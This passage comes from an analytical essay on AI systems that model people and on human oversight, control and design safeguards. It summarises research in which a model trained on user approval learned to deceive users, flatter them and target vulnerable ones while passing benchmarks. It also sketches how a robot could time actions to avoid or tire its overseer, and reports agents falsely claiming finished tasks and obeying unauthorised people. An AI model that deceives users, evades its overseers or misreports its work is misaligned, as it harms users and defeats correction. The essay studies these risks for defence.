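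Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, makes a similar argument about language models. A system that infers what a user doesn't know can explain it, or it can exploit the gap, for instance by leaving out a fact whose absence the user won't notice. One that predicts how an answer will make a user feel can be tactful, or it can keep telling them what they like to hear. Ward likewise expects better theory of mind to make cooperation between people and machines easier, along with deception and manipulation.

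Limiting machines' understanding of people would probably be a bad way to make them safer, though the argument might suggest it. The robot has to know what the man believes to explain the right thing to him, but it can influence him by knowing only which methods work. Without a theory of mind, it would therefore lose much of its ability to help him but keep a good deal of its power to influence him.

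### Training on approval

A machine trained to win people's approval can learn to influence them without anyone planning it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on this feedback.

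The conversations, seeded from about 128,000 different starting points, covered four kinds of use. In one, users asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail because of an error they couldn't see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the other two, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage users in a therapy setting to act on destructive urges. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

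In the therapy setting, the researchers then changed most of the users so that they rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent still rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else good advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler forms of influence in others.

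The same thing happens in the two-evening example, but here the model was real and the approval came within one or two exchanges. This also supports the view that a model needs little theory of mind to influence people. The same model did worse than guessing on Aoshima and Akiyama's questions about deceived buyers, yet it learned which users it could mislead.

Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of intent by having a trained model write out its reasoning in private before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often proposed to manipulate or deceive users for their own benefit. It rarely stated a harmful aim. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. Although they had not trained the model on any written reasoning, it came to justify whatever the training had rewarded. If manipulation required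 a stated intention to harm, most of this behaviour would not count. A nurse who read the robot's reasons for mentioning the man's daughter might likewise find only concern for his heart.

No real people took part, and the researchers describe some of the simulated feedback as unrealistic. The models are also old and small, although the same behavior appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted influence, but not how often real users would reward it.

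### Persuading real people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how well current models persuade people when told to. Its four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

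The models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After practising against the model that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

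The models' advantage seems to come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, listening or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts. This suggests that a system can persuade people well without much insight into any of them, though the experiments weren't designed to test that.

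In these conversations, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. To that extent, the influence fails the test of depending on the facts, even though giving people information is usually a respectable way to change their minds. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also barely correlated with whether participants felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05), so a controller may not realize there is anything to correct.

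When the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. All the participants had volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to a stranger about policy or a small gift, so the results may not carry over to an old man deciding about his own medicine. He also hears from his robot every evening, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

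## What human overseers can know and do

If a home-care robot makes the same remark about an old man's daughter every evening, he is unlikely to notice that it is changing his mind. A nurse who reads the robot's log each morning has a better chance, because the robot has not been influencing her. Regulators rely heavily on overseers like her. How much she can do depends partly on when she finds out, because some harms need a response before morning.

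### Watching and stopping

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates two activities that laws and technical standards often confuse. *Control* means preventing failures before or during operation, for example by setting a dose limit or pressing a stop button. *Oversight* means detecting failures, correcting them, or giving people a reason to prevent future ones, usually afterwards or through policy. An overseer who watches in real time can prevent harm only if she also has some means of control.

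The nurse with her log practises oversight, which works well for mistakes she can undo. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that misses a fraudulent payment but reverses it in time. Similarly, the nurse can renew the man's newspaper if the robot cancels it by mistake, but she can't undo the second dose of paracetamol he took last night. The log can only help her prevent another.

Whether an arrangement counts as control or oversight can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. We can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector as a machine that a person oversees, or as a single system that includes the person. Manheim and Homewood want managers to state which description they use and how the supervision works, because this affects how people run the line. If a manufacturer sells a robot and the nurse who supervises it as one safe system, her attention is part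 of that system, which is no longer safe when she is on holiday. Manheim and Homewood give a similar example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over when rain blocks its sensors, but is then used to transport children, who can't take over.

They also think a firm should have to argue that its supervision is adequate, because a "human in the loop" may be there only to approve what a computer has already decided. Some systems are too fast for anyone to oversee in real time, and others are too hard to understand. When a language model changes complex software, for instance, even the developers often don't know what the change will do. A nurse might have the same trouble with a robot that keeps making small changes to how it talks to a patient.

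### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) count intervention as part of oversight. They argue that an overseer can reliably reduce a system's risks if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A system that predicts its overseer can help or hinder her in each of these respects.

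*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option". Even if the button works, a robot that predicts the nurse's movements could leave her no occasion to press it. If it has learned that she arrives at eight, and that the man takes tablets more readily when she isn't there to side with him, it may offer the tablet at seven. A reward for every tablet taken would be enough to produce this behavior, without anyone programming the robot to avoid her. The robot could also use the same prediction to delay anything hard to undo until she arrives.

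*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about a risk and how to reduce it. The nurse needs to know what kinds of mistakes the robot makes, though she doesn't need perfect knowledge. The robot could help her a great deal by modeling what she hasn't seen. For example, it could put at the top of the log that the man refused his tablet twice before accepting it. Current language models may not do this reliably, because they often fail to act on a person's ignorance even when they can state it. And a robot that did better when she didn't intervene could learn which facts she never asks about and leave them out.

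An overseer has *self-control* if she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues mention people who supervise a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose minds wander because the job is dull. Lack of sleep has a similar effect. A system that predicts an overseer's attention could send its warnings when she is most alert. It could also learn that she approves everything at the end of a double shift, and submit its requests for approval then.

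A nurse with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests their due weight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes such intentions more likely, though designers may be unable to stop somebody whose interests conflict with the role. If the nurse's employer judges her by how many tablets her patients take, the evening remarks serve her goal as well as the robot's, and she has little reason to look into them. A persuasive system might also convince a conscientious nurse not to intervene, since current models can out-argue trained debaters.

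For Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the robot's log omits the remarks and the nurse has no other way to learn of them, she lacks epistemic access. She then isn't responsible for letting them continue, even if her contract assigns her that responsibility, and blaming her would be unfair. She could still be fully responsible for the risk that he trips over the robot, because she can see it in the hallway.

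*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm the overseer causes by intervening. This depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer detects them, and whether her intervention works. In an invented example, a nurse oversees a robot. Nine in ten of the robot's medication errors leave a trace in the log, the nurse spots eight in ten of those traces, and she acts in time in half the cases she spots. She therefore prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, or 36%, of the errors.

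The share of cases that leave a trace may be much lower for influence. If only one in ten does, the overseer prevents 4 per cent of cases. Training her to spot every trace would raise this to just 5 per cent, while recording what the robot says to the man could raise it much further.

### Why people stop checking

People often accept a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is especially likely when the machine is usually right, because it's then rational to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may stop checking almost entirely, a habit that Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

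Suppose the robot takes 200 actions a day, one in a thousand is a serious mistake, and the nurse needs half a minute to check each action. If she checks them all, she spends 100 minutes a day and finds one serious mistake every five days on average, which is more than eight hours of checking per mistake. If the manufacturer makes the robot ten times more reliable, the man is safer, but she has to check for about 83 hours to find each mistake and so has even less reason to keep checking.

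The nurse could save time by letting software choose which entries she reads, but the software has to choose the right ones. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, a machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, which makes the joint decision more accurate on some tasks. In the Panadol case, however, the robot would probably produce only one answer, that the man wants another painkiller, so the nurse would never see the case.

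The order in which the nurse learns things matters too. A judge who sees a high computed risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it. People seem to resist such effects better if they have to think about a case themselves before deciding, although they like the system less. The nurse could ask the man how his week went before she reads the robot's summary. Holding her to account may make her more attentive, but if she must write a report only when she overrules the robot, she may overrule it less often.

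Experiments on whether human oversight works have given mixed results. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught an automated system's errors and others in which they overruled a system that was right. Practice with deliberately inserted errors and displays of the system's confidence help only sometimes.

Military targeting leaves much less time. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral quoted by The Innovator, said that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. One person working round the clock would have 86 seconds per target, while fifty people working eight-hour shifts would have 24 minutes per target. We therefore can't tell from the daily total whether human control is only nominal without knowing how many people check the targets and what they see.

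Commentators disagree about how much control human overseers keep. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that humans have not left the loop in the American campaign known as Epic Fury and that their judgement remains central to targeting. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, instead predicts that people under pressure from machine-speed systems will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much or change settings without permission, and at best keep up an illusion of control. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that a human in the loop sometimes makes the outcome worse. These claims are arguments rather than measurements, though anyone with 86 seconds per target could be expected to bundle decisions.

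### Reading intentions or measuring behaviour

More time might not help if the people who approve targets can't tell what the system is doing. The neuroscientist Maoz (2026) raises this worry in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*. He sees an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what a person can understand before approving an attack. He argues that human approval offers false comfort while this gap remains, so he calls for research on how AI systems work internally.

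A critic replied that such systems have no intentions to find. The critic's main example was an American strike that destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than a hundred children. By the critic's account, a preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence, and public satellite images showed a sports field next to the building. A program that only flags old data might have caught the error, and engineers could measure how often it misses such errors. The American command has confirmed using AI to process intelligence in the campaign, but that doesn't establish that AI chose this target.

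The critic would therefore split a targeting system into small parts, publish the error rate of each, and require every part to do better than the people who now do the same job. Officers would be accountable for using a weapon whose performance they know, as they already are for cruise missiles whose guidance software they don't understand. The critic supports research on the inner workings of networks, but would treat any explanation of why a system behaves as it does as a hypothesis to test.

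For systems that model people, I think the critic is right to distrust stated reasons, given how readily Williams and colleagues' model justified its harmful advice. But measured behaviour can also mislead. An error rate averaged over all users would have hidden that advice, which the model gave to only a small minority. A cruise missile's accuracy doesn't depend on what the officer believes, whereas a system that models its users may treat each of them differently. Testers would have to measure how it treats particular kinds of people over many conversations, and they might not know which kinds to try. Research on the network's inner workings could help, for example by revealing that it sorts users by how easily they give approval. Testers would then have to check how this sorting affects its behaviour.

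### Setting the terms in advance

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves, pose a further difficulty for overseers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, at dozens of items an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose most of the time she hoped to save. If she only reviewed general patterns afterwards, she might notice a problem too late.

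In one week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason. Most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The agent's user considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to the pattern if she saw it, but she can't see it from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer do more of her work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes a *normative agenda* that covers what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she reviews what it did over many actions and revises the agenda. They call this *anticipatory* oversight and intend it to supplement intervention during operation. The agenda states distal reasons, which a human secretary would pick up through training and conversation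 but an agent may not.

This also answers Veluwenkamp's worry that we can't tell from shared moral reasons whose reasons a system follows. Anyone may have reason to want students to be well taught, but the agenda contains reasons the supervisor has because she supervises these particular students.

The system has to represent the reasons in its agenda in a form that allows for exceptions, so a closed list of rules isn't enough. The agent may generally turn down journalists, for instance, but not one who is also an old collaborator. The system also has to keep records that a person can read across many actions, and take up her corrections without full retraining each time. Baum and colleagues hold that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that needs anticipatory oversight but can't meet these demands. They find the evidence on current agents sobering. In live tests by Shapira and others,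 agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and sometimes reported finishing tasks that they hadn't.

An agenda for the care robot might state that the man decides about his own medicine, and that the robot must call the nurse if he asks for a painkiller within four hours of the last one. This trigger is useful because anyone can observe it. Baum and colleagues also mention triggers based on the agent's uncertainty, but the robot would not set these off in the Panadol case because it isn't uncertain. When the nurse reviews a month of records, she could count how often the robot mentioned the man's daughter before he took his tablet. If she checked only whether he took it each day, she would miss how often this happened.

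If harm occurs anyway, Baum and colleagues hold the person who set the agenda to *strict moral answerability*. She owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Kiener replies that she had that opportunity earlier, when she took precautions against harms of that type. If the robot failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the manufacturer must answer too, and neither party's duty reduces the other's.

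This gives the man's family somebody to turn to even when nobody deserves blame, but it doesn't give the man any more control over what happens to him, because an explanation comes after the harm.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspections can end up being done for show, without changing anything. They also limit their account of responsibility to agents with a single principal, the person who delegates the work. The care robot arguably has two, because it should serve the man's wishes but the nurse would write and review the agenda. If she thinks his heart matters more than his dizziness, the robot could follow her agenda and still leave him with no say.

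Another problem arises if the agent can influence the person who sets the agenda. In each cycle, she reads its records and explanations, discovers what she cares about and revises the agenda. If the explanations are persuasive, she may gradually revise the agenda to match what the agent already does. The agent's behavior would then fit the agenda better each cycle, and she would reasonably take this for progress. To guard against this, she could keep the first version of the agenda and ask a colleague who hasn't read the agent's explanations to compare it with the latest one.

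### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires designers to make such systems ones that people can oversee effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
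- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A care robot would probably belong to the second group, if the Act counts it as high-risk at all.

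The duties correspond fairly closely to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power and epistemic access. The clause on automation bias is weaker, because someone can know about the bias and still be too tired or busy to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for focusing on providers (the firms that supply a system) and so failing to deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that assigns one nurse to watch forty robots creates such a context, even if the manufacturer has clearly warned about the bias.

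Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. The provider would have to build a system that can follow an agenda, and the organisation that uses the system could be responsible for writing it. Article 26 separately requires that organisation to appoint competent overseers.

Article 14 doesn't mention systems that model their users or overseers. Its clause on capacities and limits could cover such systems, since a robot's ability to predict when a nurse will object is a capacity she would want to know about. But a provider could plausibly comply by describing how accurately the robot recognises tablets, without telling her what the robot has learned about her.

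The Act's ban on manipulation comes closer. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability in similarly harmful ways. The Act's prohibitions have been enforceable since 2 February 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026), and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendments did not suspend them.

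The ban might still not cover the evening remarks. They are true, because the man's daughter does worry, and the robot may have found them by trial and error without anyone intending it. A court would also have to find significant harm in the man taking a tablet that his doctor prescribed. If the tablet made him dizzy enough to fall, the case would be stronger, but it would rest more on the fall than on his loss of say in the decision.

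American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (Defense Department Directive 3000.09), but it doesn't always require a person in the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) found that the department's strategy and policy commit to a human in the loop only once, in the 2022 review of nuclear weapons. The article defends this approach, arguing that planners should first decide what the human has to do, whereas talk of a loop starts from the machine's task and then fits a person in. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues that the department should adopt meaningful human control of AI.

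A standard of appropriate human judgement is flexible enough to cover weapons as different as a missile-defence battery and a drone, but it doesn't specify how far a machine may shape that judgement. If targeting software learned which kinds of evidence a commander finds convincing and showed her those first, she would still be exercising her own judgement when she approved the strike, but it would be hard to say whether her level of judgement was appropriate.

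## Safeguards built into the system and its domain of use

An overseer can act only on what she notices, and a system that models people may affect what she notices. Designers can remove some of the danger in advance by choosing which tasks the system may do, how it models people and which results it is rewarded for.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties for designers to aim for. The group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, brainstormed ways to meet the two conditions and sorted the results. They think a system that completely lacks any one of the properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four doesn't guarantee it. They illustrate the properties with self-driving cars and software that scores video job interviews, but don't test them.

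### A domain with moral limits

Makers of self-driving cars specify an *operational design domain*, which is the set of road, weather and traffic conditions that their cars can handle. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions. The first property extends this to a *moral* operational design domain, which also covers what the system ought to do. For example, a person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to.

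Designers need to specify a system's domain of use and keep it there. Geofencing keeps a vehicle within a set area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its limits. A home-care robot's domain might include cooking and fetching but leave medicine to the locked dispenser, so that the robot does less harm if it misreads the old man. A rule against putting anything in his food without his knowledge would prevent the worst way of overriding him.

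Restricting the domain is less useful against influence. Mentioning the man's daughter is ordinary conversation, and a robot that could never mention her would be a strange companion. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and can't express them as quantities. They argue that people, not the system, should decide when to cross an unclear boundary, and may decide that a setting is unsuitable for AI altogether. That is sensible if somebody is available to decide, but at night in the man's flat, the only dependable limits are those the robot can check itself, such as whether a tablet came from the dispenser.

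### What each side needs to know about the other

The second property is that people and machines have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of each other, their tasks and their surroundings. This property mainly addresses misreading. The representations can differ, but they must not leave a gap, such as when a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

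The Panadol case may have such a gap. Suppose the man assumes that a care robot would warn him about a double dose, while the robot assumes that anyone who asks for a drug knows what is in it. Then neither of them checks. The gap could be closed if the robot had a better model of the man's beliefs, or if the man knew that the robot never checks.

Designers therefore have to decide what each side needs to represent, and in how much detail. A car might need only a pedestrian's position and path, or also her height, age and intentions. For the care robot, a first attempt might look like this:

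| Situation | What the robot represents | What the man knows about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| He asks for a painkiller | Which medicines he thinks are different drugs | Whether it checks his earlier doses |
| He pushes a tablet away | That this is a refusal | That a refusal settles the matter for tonight |
| He asks for help with his buttons | That he wants to keep dressing himself | That it follows his latest request unless he tells it otherwise |
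| It talks to him about his heart | Which facts he hasn't heard | Whether it learns which remarks persuade him |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to validate a system's assumptions about people, including those implicit in its software. Asking a few hundred patients which of their medicines contain paracetamol would easily test the assumption that people know what is in the drugs they request. The researchers also suggest combining learned models of people with explicit symbolic ones. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they doubt that a machine can infer people's wishes from behaviour alone, but they expect such inference to help keep the representations aligned.

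The robot can also act to check what he understands. It could hold out the packet and wait before opening it, much as a car can edge forward to see whether a pedestrian has noticed it.

This property has a weakness because two representations can be made compatible by changing either one. If the robot's model wrongly represents the man as wanting his tablet, the robot can correct the model or change what the man wants. If it changed his mind through a winter of remarks about his daughter, the model would then match his wishes perfectly. The representations therefore need to include both that he wants the tablet and how he came to want it.

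### Ability, authority and responsibility

The third property is that nobody should have more authority over a system than they have the ability to use, or more responsibility than authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this rule from Flemisch and others, and hold that only humans can have responsibility. A driver who gets a warning at the last second has the authority to steer but not the ability. Similarly, a manager who signs off hiring recommendations without assessing any candidates has authority over the decision but not the ability to use it.

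This mostly concerns overriding. The robot can crush a tablet into the man's tea, so its designers must deny it the authority to do so. The man has the authority to refuse, but the robot must also recognise his refusal, and he must be able to stop it with stiff fingers. If the nurse is responsible for his medicine but reads the log only in the morning, her responsibility exceeds her ability to intervene. Her employer could set up live alerts or make somebody else responsible at night.

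But people's abilities change, so a balance that is right at the start may not last. Drivers who rarely drive lose skill, and the man lost his ability to do up buttons. One remedy is *shared control*, in which person and machine do the task together. If he did the large buttons while the robot did the cuffs, he would get dressed a little more slowly but keep more of his skill.

The fourth property is a two-way link between the system's actions and people. The forward link means that anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system is aware of their responsibility at the time. The backward link means that an investigator can readily trace any consequence to the human decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

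For the evening remarks, the backward link might run from the tablet he took to the remark before it, then to the objective that rewarded every tablet taken, and then to the product manager who chose that objective. The forward link should have made her realise that she was deciding how the robot would treat reluctant patients. In practice, many people and devices contribute to one result, so there may be no single decision to trace it to. The paper proposes designing the organisation along with the software, so that staff log their decisions as they make them. Such a record can show how influence arose even if many people share the blame, but it doesn't prevent further remarks.

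### Who else belongs in the design

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) derives nine principles from work in defence, driving and healthcare. Some restate the tracking and tracing conditions and the distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Others add practical demands, such as involving a wide range of people in design, evaluating the system after release, and building in redundancy so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster.

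The framework arranges people and organisations by their distance from the machine. Closest to the care robot are the man and perhaps a remote supervisor. Next come the manufacturer, whoever trains the users, and the flat with its visitors. Government, regulators and society are furthest away. A designer identifies these parts, works out how those near the machine and those further away can control it, and then examines tracing and tracking. This can reveal that someone is missing. For example, a manufacturer that drew the diagram might notice that it left out the pharmacist, the person most likely to know about the two names for one drug.

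Calvert also distinguishes two ways control can improve. In *distal updating*, somebody outside decides on a change, such as new software or more training for the user. In *proximal updating*, the user or the machine learns from experience. For a system that models people, proximal updating needs more caution than Calvert gives it. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval learned from experience which users would welcome harmful advice. A robot's learning about the man increases his control only if somebody outside can check what it has learned.

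The framework covers all three ways of losing control in principle, but it says little about how to prevent any of them. Calvert treats the technical side of making a system follow human reasons as out of scope, and gives a worked example rather than a trial. In the example, doctors approve an AI system's diagnoses before treatment, and the system alerts them when its confidence is low.

### Asking before acting

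The off-switch game showed that a robot uncertain about a person's wishes can have a reason to defer to that person, but a robot that asked about everything would be useless. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that organises somebody's week. It could reasonably move a routine appointment without permission, but should ask before it cancels an important meeting. The paper also reviews earlier work that treats asking a question as an action, worth taking when the value of the information outweighs the burden of interrupting the person.

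Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that interrupting the man costs 1 point, bringing him the wrong biscuit costs 2 and a double dose costs 200. If his answer always reveals a mistake, the robot should ask whenever

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

The robot should therefore ask about biscuits only when a mistake is more likely than not, and about painkillers when the chance of one exceeds 1 in 200. This seems about right. But in the Panadol case, the robot might be 99.9 per cent sure that he knows what he is asking for. The expected benefit of asking is then 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 points, so it doesn't ask.

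The error lies in the probability the robot put into the formula. It used its own confidence, and its model excludes the mistake the patient is making. Suppose trials with other patients had shown that 2 in 100 such requests rested on a misunderstanding, even when the robot was 99.9 per cent sure. At that rate, a question would save 0.02 × 200 = 4 points and would be well worth asking. Mirsky and colleagues similarly distinguish between how confident a system sounds and how well it can tell its correct judgements from its mistakes. They suggest basing statements of confidence on demonstrated performance.

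A question also has to contain the right information. If the robot asks "Do you want the Panadol?", he will sincerely say yes. It needs to say "That's paracetamol, and you had some at two o'clock." Language models can often state what a person doesn't know but fail to use it, so a designer might not want to rely on the robot to include this information. A fixed message that gives the ingredient and the time of the last dose would need no model of his beliefs.

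Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that passing a decision to a person is pointless if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. Their review reports no measurements of how often systems ask or when people stop listening, so we can still only guess how many questions a care robot should ask. Reserving questions for actions that are hard to undo would at least reduce the number.

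Asking the man mainly helps prevent the robot from misreading him. It also helps prevent the robot from overriding him if the robot must follow his answer, but it can make him easier to influence, because whoever words a question can steer the reply. A robot could change the man's decision by choosing which facts to mention, even if each was true. It would have fewer chances to do so if a pharmacist wrote the questions about medicine in advance.

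### Showing people what the system believes about them

People could correct a system's picture of them more easily if they could see it. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, built an interpretable model of players' mental states for a rescue game in Minecraft. Players had ten minutes to find 34 injured victims in a damaged building. A beep told them when they were near a room with a victim, but the researchers didn't tell every player what the beep meant.

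The model has three parts. The first keeps a map of what the player has seen, in which older information gradually fades. The second predicts where the player intends to go next, and the third works out a route there. Only the second part is a neural network, so the researchers made it easier to interpret by aligning directions in its internal representation with ten named concepts, such as the time left, whether a victim is in view and what the player knows about the beep. If the model predicts that a player will walk past a door despite a beep, and the most active concept is "doesn't know what the beep means", a helper knows to explain the beep.

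The researchers had recordings of 75 games and tested the model on a fifth of them. It predicted the player's next destination correctly 73 per cent of the time without the concepts and 84 per cent with them, so making the model readable didn't reduce accuracy. But accuracy depended heavily on the choice of concepts. Without those about what players knew, it fell to 69 per cent. When the researchers also removed the concepts about time, it fell to 41 per cent, far below that of the model with no concepts. When they started from an already trained network, accuracy fell only to 55 per cent.

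This is a useful warning for designers of care robots. If they give a robot concepts for pain, hunger and tiredness but none for confusing two drugs, its account of the man will be easy to read but wrong. The game's designers could also label their recordings because they knew what they had told each player, whereas nobody has such labels for what an old man knows.

Oguntola and colleagues didn't test whether players could correct the model. Mirsky and colleagues propose an arrangement that would make corrections easier, in which a language model suggests interpretations of a person and a separate record keeps the evidence for each, its uncertainty and its history. The man's record might contain this entry:

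*Wants his heart tablet after supper. Evidence: took it on 26 of the last 30 evenings, 19 of them after a remark about his daughter.*

He or the nurse could correct the first sentence if it were wrong. The second sentence is more valuable because it shows influence that a bare list of wishes would omit.

The robot also has to interpret corrections properly. "No tablet" could mean that he doesn't want it tonight, that the robot has misjudged what he cares about, or that it should stop offering him medicine. Mirsky and colleagues add that a system needs to recognise when its representation can't express what somebody is trying to teach it. For example, if the record has no entry for dizziness, the robot can't store his correction about it.

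The nurse would still need to test whether the robot acts on the record, for example by changing an entry and seeing whether the robot behaves differently. The man can't correct a mistake about drugs if he shares it, so a pharmacist should be able to read at least that part of the record.

### Objectives that give no credit for changing people

A record helps people notice a robot's influence, whereas a different objective could remove the robot's reason to influence them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world they call *delicate*, where it is hard to specify what we want and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers would struggle to specify which beliefs a recommendation system should encourage, and most people wouldn't want them to try.

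The paper represents the situation as a causal diagram with two paths from the robot's action to the man's approval, one through his health and the other through his wishes. An ordinary robot can have an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to its reward, including his wishes.

The *path-specific objective* removes the second path from the calculation. In simplified notation, an ordinary robot scores an action a as U(a, Z_a), where U is the total reward and Z_a is the delicate state that the action would produce. The modified robot uses

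U(a, Z_d)

where Z_d is the delicate state that would have resulted from a default action d, such as doing nothing. The robot still gets credit for making him less dizzy, but none for making him easier to please. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a robot with this objective has no incentive to control the delicate state.

In the earlier example, an ordinary robot scored 10 points for two evenings of remarks and 8 for two evenings of help. If the default is doing nothing, the new objective scores both evenings by the man's original wishes. Two evenings of remarks now score −4 and two evenings of help still score 8, so the robot helps him.

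In effect, the robot goes by the wishes he would have had without it. Those wishes can still change, so if his brother's heart attack would have made him keener on the tablet anyway, the calculation includes that change. As Carroll and colleagues warned, this means the robot can't help him improve his wishes and may still influence them.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a robot with no incentive to change somebody may still change them as a side effect. Their method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that undirected behaviour is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves when influences pull them in many directions. An old man who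 lives alone and mostly talks to his robot has fewer influences to counter the robot's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable, and that related methods rely on the same unstated assumption.

The calculation also depends on how the man's wishes would have developed if the robot had acted differently, which nobody can observe. Except for effects within a single step, experiments can't determine these values without further assumptions. The robot has to predict them with its model of the man, so the safeguard relies on the same partial model it is meant to guard against.

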